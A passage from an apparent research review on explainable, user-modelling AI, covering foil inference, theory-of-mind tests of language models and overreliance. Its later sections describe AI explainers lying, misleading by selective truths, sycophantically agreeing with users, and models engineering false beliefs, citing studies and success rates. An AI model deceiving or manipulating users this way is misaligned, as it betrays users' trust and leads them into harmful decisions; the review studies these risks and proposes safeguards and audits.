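*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fits its explanations more closely to individuals. It explains plans for teams of robots and human workers, such as a plan for constructing an office building. The system uses the user's profession, past feedback and estimated attention and understanding to choose how detailed and formal the explanation should be, and whether to write it as a paragraph or a list. For example, it might give a tired engineer a few bullet points at the end of the day.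 It adapts how the plan is presented but does not correct particular false beliefs about it.

In the user test, thirty-two people rated an explanation designed for their profession, said what detail, tone and format they would prefer, and then rated a second explanation that followed those preferences. This tested what happens when a system asks people what they want, but not whether it can work this out from their attention.

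| Ratings of detail, tone and format for the construction plan | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 finance and management experts | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Nearly a third of the ratings fell even though participants received what they asked for. They may not have known what they wanted, or the language model may not have delivered it clearly. Of the 19 people whose first explanation was supposed to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary. Most participants said the second explanation helped them understand the plan better, but reading about the same plan twice might have done that anyway. Comparison with a control group that received a second explanation without adaptation would have shown whether the adaptation helped.

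Sometimes a plain description is enough to raise people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how various AI models had reached their decisions, with and without a description by a language model. The descriptions raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points out of five and trust by 0.26. Ratings rose most among people who had seen few such charts before. The descriptions may have made difficult charts easier to read, which would help novices most even if everyone received the same text.

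### Predicting what the system will do

A stricter test of whether people understand a system is whether they can predict its decisions. This test suits the human-aware view because an explanation that corrects M^R_h, the user's model of the system, should improve the user's predictions.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied this test to GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a related question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for instance, the related one might be about a sports car. Participants made predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and said how confident they were.

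| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but added only 14 correct predictions in 700. Users who judged the explanations by how much clearer everything seemed would greatly overestimate their value.

Participants' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they included a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some were misleading. One participant read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

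Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. In a wider set of tests, a weaker model's predictions improved by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time. Researchers who use language models as substitutes for users could therefore badly overestimate how much an explanation helps people. The more encouraging results on self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could have the same problem, because other models made the predictions.

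GPT-4 is an old model and gave every participant the same explanation, so the experiment does not show how well an explanation from a newer model, or one better fitted to the user, would work. The exercise experiment does not show this either, because its final test measured what people had learned about exercise, not about the AI. In the search-and-rescue studies of model reconciliation, the people playing the commander judged plans that the robot had already made. A direct test would give some people fitted explanations and others a standard one, then ask both groups to predict what the system would do next.

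### Offering evidence instead of a recommendation

Better explanations do not necessarily protect people from bad advice. In the exercise experiment, people with AI help followed its wrong suggestions more than half the time, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Some would have chosen the wrong exercise anyway, because the simulated AI made mistakes that laypeople tend to make. But when the AI was wrong, people with its help answered only 14% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without AI. The published averages imply that people accepted right advice about 73% of the time, only a little more often than they accepted wrong advice.

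Earlier studies had found overreliance across many tasks and styles of explanation. A common diagnosis is that people accept the recommendation and only skim the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that recommendations with explanations did not make people better at a task, even when the explanations contained facts that could have helped them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance by making people decide before they saw the AI's advice, but people disliked this.

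In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed a more radical solution, that systems stop recommending answers and explaining them. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user suggests possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each one. If a trainer suggested resistance training for Natalie, the system might show evidence that it would build muscle but do little for her flexibility. The trainer could then ask about pilates and compare the evidence. The system would not pick the best exercise, so the trainer would have no recommendation to accept without thinking.

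Evaluative AI also largely avoids having to guess the foil, the alternative the user has in mind but hasn't stated, because the user supplies every option the system discusses. It goes further than letting users question a planner's decision, because there the system still proposes a plan first and the user has to find fault with it.

There is some evidence for this approach. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an interactive version in which people could revise their ideas and see how the evidence fitted them. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people seemed to find this no less pleasant to use, unlike systems that only criticise decisions users have already made. In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Ahn and Alikhani also describe research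 on selective explanations in which users relied less on the system when they helped decide what the explanations contained.

Users must do more work with this approach, however. Ahn and Alikhani doubt that people who ignore an ordinary explanation will engage with a more demanding one, especially if they prefer to decide by intuition. People may also never think of the best option. Laypeople in the exercise study chose the best of seven listed exercises less than a third of the time, and a doctor facing an unusual disease has no such list.

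Evaluative AI also works only if the user is the one making the decision. An applicant refused a loan needs to know why, and evidence about other decisions does not replace that explanation. The commander of the rescue robot may want to understand a route the robot has already taken.

The results of the exercise experiment partly answer Miller. People who received recommendations with predicted foils improved at the task, so a recommendation need not prevent learning if the explanation engages them. They also felt freer than people who received one-sided explanations, and they didn't have to commit to an answer first. For a hospital that wants its doctors to keep their skills, this learning is an advantage over ordinary recommendations. But predicted foils did not reduce overreliance, so Miller's concern about it stands.

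Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this was because the foil was even worse than the AI's wrong suggestion, so people chose the better of two bad options. A foil that was sometimes the right answer might have made them more cautious. But the system can't deliberately offer the right answer as a foil, because it can't detect when its own suggestion is wrong.

Explanations that responded to people's own answers did not reduce overreliance either. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they decide first and then see a one-sided explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why the user's own choice is worse makes the AI more persuasive, even when it is mistaken. If so, a more accurate model of what the user thinks could make a system's mistakes more harmful.

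The damage might also last. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people who learned faulty reasoning from incorrect explanations kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. In the exercise experiment, the facts in the explanations were true even when the recommendation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident in its advice. This helps only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

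They also mention a design close to Miller's, in which the system would make no recommendation and would only point out something the user may be overlooking, such as that aerobic exercise helps with weight loss. Users would still make up their own minds, and they could learn about considerations they would not have thought to ask about. But this version of evaluative AI would still need a user model to work out what users were overlooking.

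## Whether an AI system can tell what its user believes

A user model helps only if it is accurate. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the model, by drawing the commander's faulty map or surveying laypeople about exercise. A system in everyday use has to infer its user's beliefs from what they say and do, and often it has little to go on beyond the question "why?"

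### What people hear in a bare "why?"

To answer that question, the system first has to identify the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people do this, using short stories such as the following. Frank would like the room to be cooler, but Sally would not. The air conditioning would cool it better than an open window, and it is hotter outdoors than indoors. Sally opens the window. Someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The questioner could mean:

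- Why did Sally open it instead of Frank?
- Why did she open it instead of leaving it closed?
- Why did she open it instead of turning on the air conditioning?

The study used 15 stories, made up of five scenarios with three versions each. In another version of this one, Sally wants cooler air too, and the air outside is cooler. The 200 participants were in four groups of about 50. One group read all the stories and chose what they thought each questioner meant. The other three groups each answered a different question about the same stories, and their answers tested three cues that people might use to find the foil.

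| Cue | What participants answered | Variation in foil choices that the cue explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? (before learning what Sally did) | 0.33 |
| Closeness | Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.37 |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | 0.67 |

Hindsight was clearly the best single predictor, and all three cues together did only slightly better (0.72). In a second analysis, prior expectation predicted people's choices less well than treating every foil as equally likely.

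Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that hindsight works better because the event is informative. Before Sally does anything, Frank seems likely to act, because he is the one who wants cooler air. Once she has opened the window, she apparently wants to cool the room too, perhaps as a favour to him, and the question becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning.

This complicates model reconciliation, in which the natural foil is whatever the user's model of the system, M^R_h, predicted. Suppose the commander expects the rescue robot to wait for orders, but it sets off on the long route. If the commander asks "Why did you go that way?", the foil is probably the short path rather than waiting. The robot would have to update M^R_h with what the commander has just seen before looking for the foil.

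The wording may have slightly inflated the advantage of hindsight, since both the hindsight question and the possible meanings of "why" contained the word "instead". More seriously, participants had to assume the questioner knew the same facts they did, but users of AI systems often ask because they lack a fact, as the commander does. The stories were also in writing, whereas a speaker can reveal the foil by stressing a word ("Why did *Sally* open the window?").

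Even the kind of answer the user wants may be unclear. Joo, Yousif and Keil point out in *Implicit questions shape information preferences* that "why" can mean "how" or "for what purpose". Someone who asks why a robot's arm is tucked in may want to hear that a particular command moved it there, or that the position keeps the robot from toppling over.

### How language models interpret the same question

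Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the stories to four language models, asking each model every question 50 times. They compared each model's most common choice of foil with people's most common choice.

| Model | Stories in which the choices matched, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Random guessing would match in about five stories, so only Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2 clearly did better. But these two models' choices of foil were less consistent with their other answers than people's were. Judgments about what could have happened instead explained 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 31% in Llama's, compared with 67% in people's. Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that the models reproduce common human answers without working out what the questioner found surprising.

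That may be true, but the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. Newer models have since appeared. Other recent tests suggest that written reasoning makes a large difference, though they concern beliefs in general rather than foils.

### Passing tests of false belief

Researchers usually test theory of mind in language models with stories like the one about Sally and Anne. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Michal Kosinski in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

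Small changes to such stories can make models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still got the person's belief wrong. According to Keller and Eisenmann, later work by Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. When the story spelled out what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors disappeared.

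An explainer could easily make the same kind of mistake. A robot might represent false beliefs correctly and still misjudge what the commander believes, because it overlooks that the commander's video feed shows the blocked passage.

Whether language models have a theory of mind is still contested, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) looked inside two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, for the mechanism that solves the task. It found that one group of components tracks whether a representation, such as a character's belief, differs from the current state of the world, and another group retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared in stories about photographs that no longer matched the scene, which involve no minds.

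It may not matter much for explanation if these models only imitate a theory of mind, as some readers will conclude. The commander's old map is much like an outdated photograph, and the robot mainly has to keep it separate from the facts.

### Acting on what someone believes

An explainer also has to use the user's beliefs to decide what to say. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between describing beliefs and acting on them the literal–functional gap.

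The gap can be very large in small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The model was probably predicting what characters would do if they knew all the facts. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%. All three small models tested still had difficulty with beliefs that changed during a story, which is a bad sign for conversational explanations, where each answer changes what the user believes.

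Larger models are better at telling what someone else believes. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a game that resembles explanation because the model has to judge what another player already knows. Characters move objects between containers and go in and out of a room, so some of them miss a change. One character then has to say what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player what is in one, or do nothing. Asking or telling loses half a point, so the model should tell a teammate only what the teammate doesn't know.

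When models had to act without first writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Ackerman also compared the actions of some of the more capable models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with their answers to direct questions about the same scenes.

| What the model had to recognise | Correct when asked | Correct when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knows what is in the container | 95.0% | 89.3% |
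| A teammate's false belief | 99.7% | 64.3% |
| Whether the model's own information may be out of date | 61.5% | 53.2% |

(Guessing would score about 50% on the actions.)

Without written reasoning, models tended to tell the character the answer even when the character was a teammate who already believed it. An explainer that did this would keep telling users what they already know, which a user model should prevent. When the models could reason in writing first, the best ones made almost no mistakes.

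Explaining also means getting someone else to believe something. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told models what certain characters should end up believing, and the models had to bring this about by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models did less well. Both people and models found true beliefs easier to bring about than false ones, which is encouraging because an honest explainer only needs to bring about true ones. But GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the same task was moved to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a hospital.

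In all of these tests, the model reads a complete record of who saw what. Nobody has such a record for a real user, whose beliefs about a machine may come from years of using other machines.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested how well a model persuades a listener when it has to find out what the listener believes. OpenAI's o3 had to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its mind only in response to relevant facts. When o3 could see what the listener knew and wanted, it did extremely well. When it had to ask, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both cases.

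This result is the most worrying one for human-aware AI, because o3 did well on the version of the task that resembles model reconciliation but failed on the version that resembles explaining things to a stranger. o3 is an older model, though, and the listener was unusually unhelpful. But when o3 talked to human listeners, it persuaded them better than other people did. A system can evidently persuade people without working out what they believe, so a satisfied user is not good evidence of an accurate user model.

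Telling a model to consider the other party before it acts can improve its performance. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. When GPT-4.1 had to predict the employer's move first, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek also earned more this way, even though their predictions were no better than chance, so the extra step can improve a model's choices without giving it an accurate picture of the other player. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of differing sophistication and outperformed people without being told to predict their moves first.

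Together, these studies suggest that a strong model that reasons in writing can use a description of someone's beliefs quite well, but there is much less evidence that it can infer those beliefs from an ordinary conversation.

### Users who model the AI

People can also adapt to the system. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral problems, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right. The estimated improvement was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, although Llama scored only 39% by itself.

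Language models rated each person's messages for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not clearly better alone. They also got better replies on questions where they considered the AI's perspective more than usual, so differences in chatbot experience don't fully explain the link.

The evidence is only suggestive. The estimated extra benefit when working with the AI was 0.65 on the study's scale (uncertainty range 0.02 to 1.26), though a narrower measure of perspective-taking gave a clearer result. The ratings also came from the same messages that produced the AI's replies, so they may partly measure how well people write requests. Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the length and readability of the messages, but they accept that their study cannot establish cause and effect.

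They also compared these conversations with an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and explanations from an AI. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. But in the conversations, people improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself. The tasks and systems differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some support to letting users question a system instead of giving them a fixed explanation.

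A user who understands the system well can tell it much of what it would otherwise need a user model to infer. If the commander asks, "Why didn't you take the short path, which is clear on my map?", the question contains both the foil (the short path) and the mistaken belief (that the path is clear). The robot only has to compare the question with its own map.

But this reduces the need for a user model mainly among people who already understand the system, who need explanations least. Someone who misunderstands the robot will often ask the wrong question or none. Relying on users to adapt would also require people to be "AI-aware", which Kambhampati objected to. Riedl and Weidmann themselves conclude that people adapted to the models but the models did not yet adapt to people, and they recommend training models to respond to what users are thinking. Their conclusion may not hold for newer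 models, since GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024.

### What to do when the system is unsure

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened. If they don't, the system has to make an assumption. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes that a machine with no evidence about a person should begin by using its own reasoning to simulate them, as children seem to do. This is a risky starting point for an explainer, because users ask for explanations when their reasoning or information differs from the system's.

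The system can instead ask the user what they meant. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the system's best guess is to be right (p), how much trouble a wrong guess would cause the user (w) and how much trouble the question would cause (q). Ignoring other costs, it should ask when

(1 − p) × w > q

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the commander is thinking of the short path, and answering the wrong question would waste 20 seconds. Guessing would waste 6 seconds on average (30% of 20), so the robot should ask which path the commander means only if asking would take less than 6 seconds of the commander's time. If a wrong answer might send the commander into an unsafe building, a mistake would do far more harm, and the robot should nearly always ask.

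The rule works only if the system has a realistic idea of p, and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that it does. Without written reasoning, models were poor at recognising that their own information might be out of date, and so failed to ask their teammates. Several recent models did as well as people when they could reason in writing. But the game tested ignorance about objects, and it may be harder for a model to recognise that it has misunderstood a question.

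A system that can ask its user questions still needs a user model. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) treats a good answer as depending on both what the user has said and what the user has left unstated, which the assistant has to estimate by asking or reasoning. Asking is one way to build a user model, but the system has to choose a useful question and act on the reply, which o3 failed to do.

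The robot could also guess what the commander meant and state the guess in its answer: "I took this route rather than the short path because debris blocks the short path." This takes only a few more words than "debris", and a commander who meant something else can say so. But the commander might accept a reasonable answer to a different question without noticing.

The system could also answer several foils at once. If the commander might be wondering about the short path, the east corridor or waiting for orders, the robot could give a reason for each. It then doesn't have to guess which one the commander has in mind or rely on a reply, but the explanation becomes up to three times as long, and people tend to assume that everything in an explanation is relevant. This approach works better in a written report than in a radio message, because readers can skip what they already know.

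For most everyday questions, naming the assumed foil seems the best default, because it takes little effort and lets the user correct the system. It doesn't help users who never ask, and none of these tests measured how well models notice a real user's false belief when the user hasn't asked a question.

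## Whether a system that models its user will explain honestly

A robot with a good estimate of what the commander believes can work out which mistakes to correct, but also which falsehoods the commander would accept. Human-aware AI researchers raised this objection to their own programme early on. In the 2018 address, Kambhampati pointed out that people can lie largely because they can model other minds, and imagined a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that systems able to manipulate people's mental models could be much worse than today's deepfakes.

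### Dropping the condition that explanations be true

Model reconciliation looks for a set of corrections, E, that makes the robot's plan π optimal in M^R_h, the user's model of the robot. False corrections can do this too. A separate condition keeps explanations true by requiring every correction to agree with M^R, the model the robot plans from. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, works out what happens if a designer drops this condition.

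In one example, a commander asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route through a pump room, and the commander asks why it isn't taking one of the direct paths on the map. Rubble blocks those paths in two places.

| What the robot could say | Corrections | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way here and here | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door to the pool | 1 | No |
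| Rubble blocks the door to the pool | 1 | No |

Any of these answers would satisfy the commander, and a search for the shortest explanation will choose one of the lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the missing door a lie of omission, because it denies something that M^R contains, and the blocked door a lie of commission, because it adds something that M^R does not. (In everyday speech a lie of omission usually means keeping quiet about something, but here both are false statements.)

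A designer could also drop the requirement that π be the best plan in M^R. The search could then find a justification for a bad plan as easily as for a good one, since it would not use M^R.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that honest explanations are at least easier to compute. A search limited to honest explanations covers up to 2ⁿ versions of the user's model, where n is the number of differences between M^R and M^R_h. Without the honesty requirement, it covers about 2 to the power of |M^R| + |M^R_h|, the total number of statements in the two models. With 20 statements in each model and 10 differences, that is about a trillion versions instead of 1,024.

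This is less reassuring than it looks, because the search tries the shortest explanations first. If a true explanation needs two corrections, a search limited to true statements may have to check all 10 single corrections and many of the 45 pairs. But if one false statement is enough, a search that allows false statements will find it among at most 40 single changes.

They also point out that somebody would have to program a planner to lie in this way. But a system that learns from users' reactions could learn to lie without anyone programming it to. The warehouse program that learned which messages made a robot's steps understandable would have learned to use false messages just as readily.

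A robot can also deceive the commander without saying anything. In another version of the story, its real goal is to relax by the pool, but it climbs over the rubble along the expected route, so the commander has nothing to ask about.

### When people accept white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people recruited online to imagine an earthquake rescue. Of these, 49 had a human teammate, 48 had a robot teammate, and 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate. In one scenario, the teammate asks about a convoluted route. A true explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, while falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would be quicker.

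Participants rated how much they agreed that the lie was fine. About 60% approved of telling it to a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell except among people with a robot teammate. Opinion was polarised in all three groups on a second lie, that an area had already been searched and was clear.

Participants were much more comfortable with an accurate explanation that the explainer had not used to choose the route, such as that two parts of the building do not connect. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a person.

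Sreedharan and colleagues conclude from the study that lay people seem open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team. This finding depends heavily on that guarantee. Participants were told that the lie achieved its purpose more effectively, and nothing in the scenario went wrong. In a real rescue, the lie might lead the commander to keep a second team away from an open door. The most tolerant answers also came from people imagining lying to a robot, so they are weak evidence of how users would feel about a robot lying to them.

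People may also accept some kinds of deception more than others. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports this pattern in a study in which 498 people each read about one kind. In one story, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a robot housekeeper films a visitor without her knowledge.

Medicine has a long history of well-meant deception, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote an ancient Hippocratic text that advises doctors to conceal most things from their patients. Support for such deception has fallen sharply among doctors and patients, partly because it erodes trust. When a deceived patient's treatment failed, courts almost always ruled against the doctor for not obtaining proper consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that AI designers should avoid deception or get users to consent to it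 in advance, and should have to show that it helps over many interactions.

A commander who had agreed in advance to occasional white lies would have reason to doubt the robot whenever it reported a blocked door, even if the door really was blocked.

### True explanations that leave the user wrong

Even if every statement has to be true, the robot can still leave the commander with a dangerous belief. Suppose the robot weighs 30 kg and takes a route through the basement that is 5 minutes longer than the short path. The commander's map wrongly shows the short path as clear, when debris blocks it, and the basement floor as sound, when it can hold only 50 kg. The robot has recorded both the debris and the weight limit.

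| What the robot tells the commander | Its route is the quickest on the corrected map | The commander knows the floor won't hold a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Debris blocks the short path | Yes | No |
| The basement floor holds only 50 kg | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is that debris blocks the short path. It is also monotonic, because learning about the floor would not change the robot's best route. The commander now has a map on which the basement is the quickest way in, and sends two paramedics after the robot.

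The robot's estimate of M^R_h included the mistake about the floor, but the robot did not correct it because the search tests only whether the robot's own plan looks best. Chakraborti and Kambhampati recognise that a minimal explanation leaves known misconceptions in place and that people will act on them later, but they write that it is unclear what the system should do about this. A system that asks questions before explaining could even use the answers to find out which false beliefs it can safely leave uncorrected.

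A designer could address this by having the robot minimise

|E| + β × L(E)

where L(E) is the expected harm from decisions the commander will make on the false beliefs that remain, and β sets how much that harm matters. The robot would then mention the floor if people were likely to follow it. But to estimate L(E), it would need to know what the commander intends to do next, which belongs to M^H, the model of the user's own goals. Avoiding this kind of harm therefore takes more user modelling, not less.

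### Lying, selecting and agreeing

The robot in this example did not aim to mislead anyone, but a company might. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has a short credit history and her file shows a default that belongs to somebody else with the same name. The system could mislead her in three ways.

- **Lying:** it says that her income is too low, when income played no part.
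- **Misleading by selection:** it mentions only the short credit history, so that she will not dispute the default.
- **Agreeing:** she says she supposes it was because she recently changed jobs, and it tells her she is right.

AI researchers call the last of these sycophancy. The system's explanation might happen to be true, but it is based on her opinion rather than on the decision. A system trained on users' ratings could easily learn to do this.

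*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie without assuming machines have intentions. A lie is a false statement that was strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure to make it true. The paper calls a system honest if it never contradicts its own beliefs. By these definitions, the bank's system can mention only the credit history and still be honest. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) makes a more useful distinction here, between rational persuasion, which uses arguments anyone can inspect and question, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

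Checking facts one at a time can miss a lie about reasons. In an example from *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that it did so "because the old cup was dirty". The old cup may well have been dirty, but the robot replaced it because it was broken. To catch the lie, a checker would also have to test whether the robot would have replaced a dirty cup that wasn't broken.

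Each kind of dishonesty needs its own test. An auditor can catch the bank's lie by comparing it with the record of the decision. To catch misleading selection, the auditor also needs to know what the applicant still believes after the explanation. To catch sycophancy, the auditor could ask the same question several times, suggesting a different reason each time, and see whether the explanation changes to match.

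### What convincing explanations do to people's judgement

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of an explanation affects how well people decide. The 320 participants judged either whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions, and the others also saw a neutral, a somewhat persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned the right answer after each one.

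The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03), but much of the increase seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong. Accepting more wrong predictions can cancel out the benefit of accepting more right ones. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations lead people to accept 3 more of every 100 right predictions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same.

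Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less, and people took much longer to answer after reading them. Perhaps the exaggerated language put them on their guard. About 23% of people who read either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The result for neutral explanations is the most worrying, because most designers would choose a sober tone and most users would trust it.

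These explanations at least supported what the model had predicted. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that support false claims. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 23,840 observations from 1,192 people. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest explanations or false labels without explanations did. One likely reason is that a deceptive explanation can be made to sound right without having to fit the facts.

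Neither experiment fitted its explanations to individual readers, so they do not show how much harm a user model would add. The tasks that Slater and colleagues set, in which models moved objects and people around to create beliefs, come closer to the planning that such deception requires. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief, and the published counts give these success rates for them:

| Model | Success rate |
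|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku | Almost 0% |

The models did this without telling anyone anything false. To make a character believe that a clock was still in the cupboard, a model could send the character out of the room before moving the clock. This misleads people by selecting what they see instead of what they hear.

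For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one, which Slater and colleagues find encouraging. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, so this protection may not last. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, and the researchers had set the goals, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than their inclinations.

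### When the picture of the user changes the answer

A user model should change which true reasons the system mentions, but not what it recommends to two people in the same situation or what it claims its reasons were. Even Kim and colleagues accept that a language model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways, citing Chen and colleagues (2024).

Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, but also one by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in which political messages tailored to individuals worked no better than general ones. Those were single messages, whereas in conversation a system has more chances to learn about the user. Such knowledge made a large difference to how o3 did with its simulated listener.

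Designers could test for unwanted effects of user modelling by asking the system the same question and changing only the information it has about the person asking. A bank's system may be explaining well when it gives a nervous applicant and a confident one different levels of detail, but if both have a disputed default and it tells only the confident one, it is using the user model against the nervous one.

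### Safeguards and what they miss

The most direct safeguard is to restore model reconciliation's original condition that the system use only statements that agree with a verified record. A separate program could enforce this condition, so that the part of the system that chooses its words could not remove it. This would rule out the missing door and the blocked door at the pool. It would not have helped the paramedics, because the robot's explanation was true. It also requires a verified record, which language models mostly lack.

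Users can sometimes correct a mistaken explanation themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrate RADAR, a planning assistant, on firefighting. When a commander questions its plan, RADAR explains that the fire chief must receive an alert before anyone deploys rescuers or large fire engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines, so RADAR corrects its own model and plans again.

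A system could also show users what it thinks they believe, and let them change it. This would help when the system has guessed wrongly, such as by assuming an engineer is a novice. But such a display is weakest where deception does most harm. If the robot showed the commander the entry "believes the basement floor is sound", the commander would confirm it as an accurate record of that belief. To prompt a correction, the robot would have to mark the entry as one it disputes, which would already reveal the problem with the floor.

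Offering a full account on request has a similar weakness, since the commander has no reason to ask for it. The closing summary that Kim and colleagues suggest might repeat the same omissions. It would help more to add a sentence to the explanation itself: "Debris blocks the short path. Our maps also differ in one way that doesn't affect my route." The commander would then know to ask about the difference. This works when only one difference remains, but people would soon ignore a robot that mentioned forty differences every time.

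The last safeguard is to judge explanations by what users believe afterwards instead of how satisfied they are. After the robot's explanation, the commander would be satisfied and could correctly say why the robot had avoided the short path. Only a question such as "Could paramedics follow the robot?" would reveal the mistake. Researchers can ask such questions before a system goes into use, and should include cases where the system is wrong, as Marusich and colleagues did. But somebody has to think of the right questions, and a company that wants its customers to stay mistaken about something will not ask about it. Outside auditors would be better placed to write the questions.

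### What the user model gives away

To explain well, a system has to collect information that many people would rather keep to themselves: what they don't know, what they get wrong and how easily they follow an argument. Some systems may also read brain signals, as a headset in Kambhampati's address does to help a robot assess its teammate's emotional state. An employer could use a record of a commander's mistakes to decide whether to promote them, and a lender could use similar records to find customers who don't understand interest rates.

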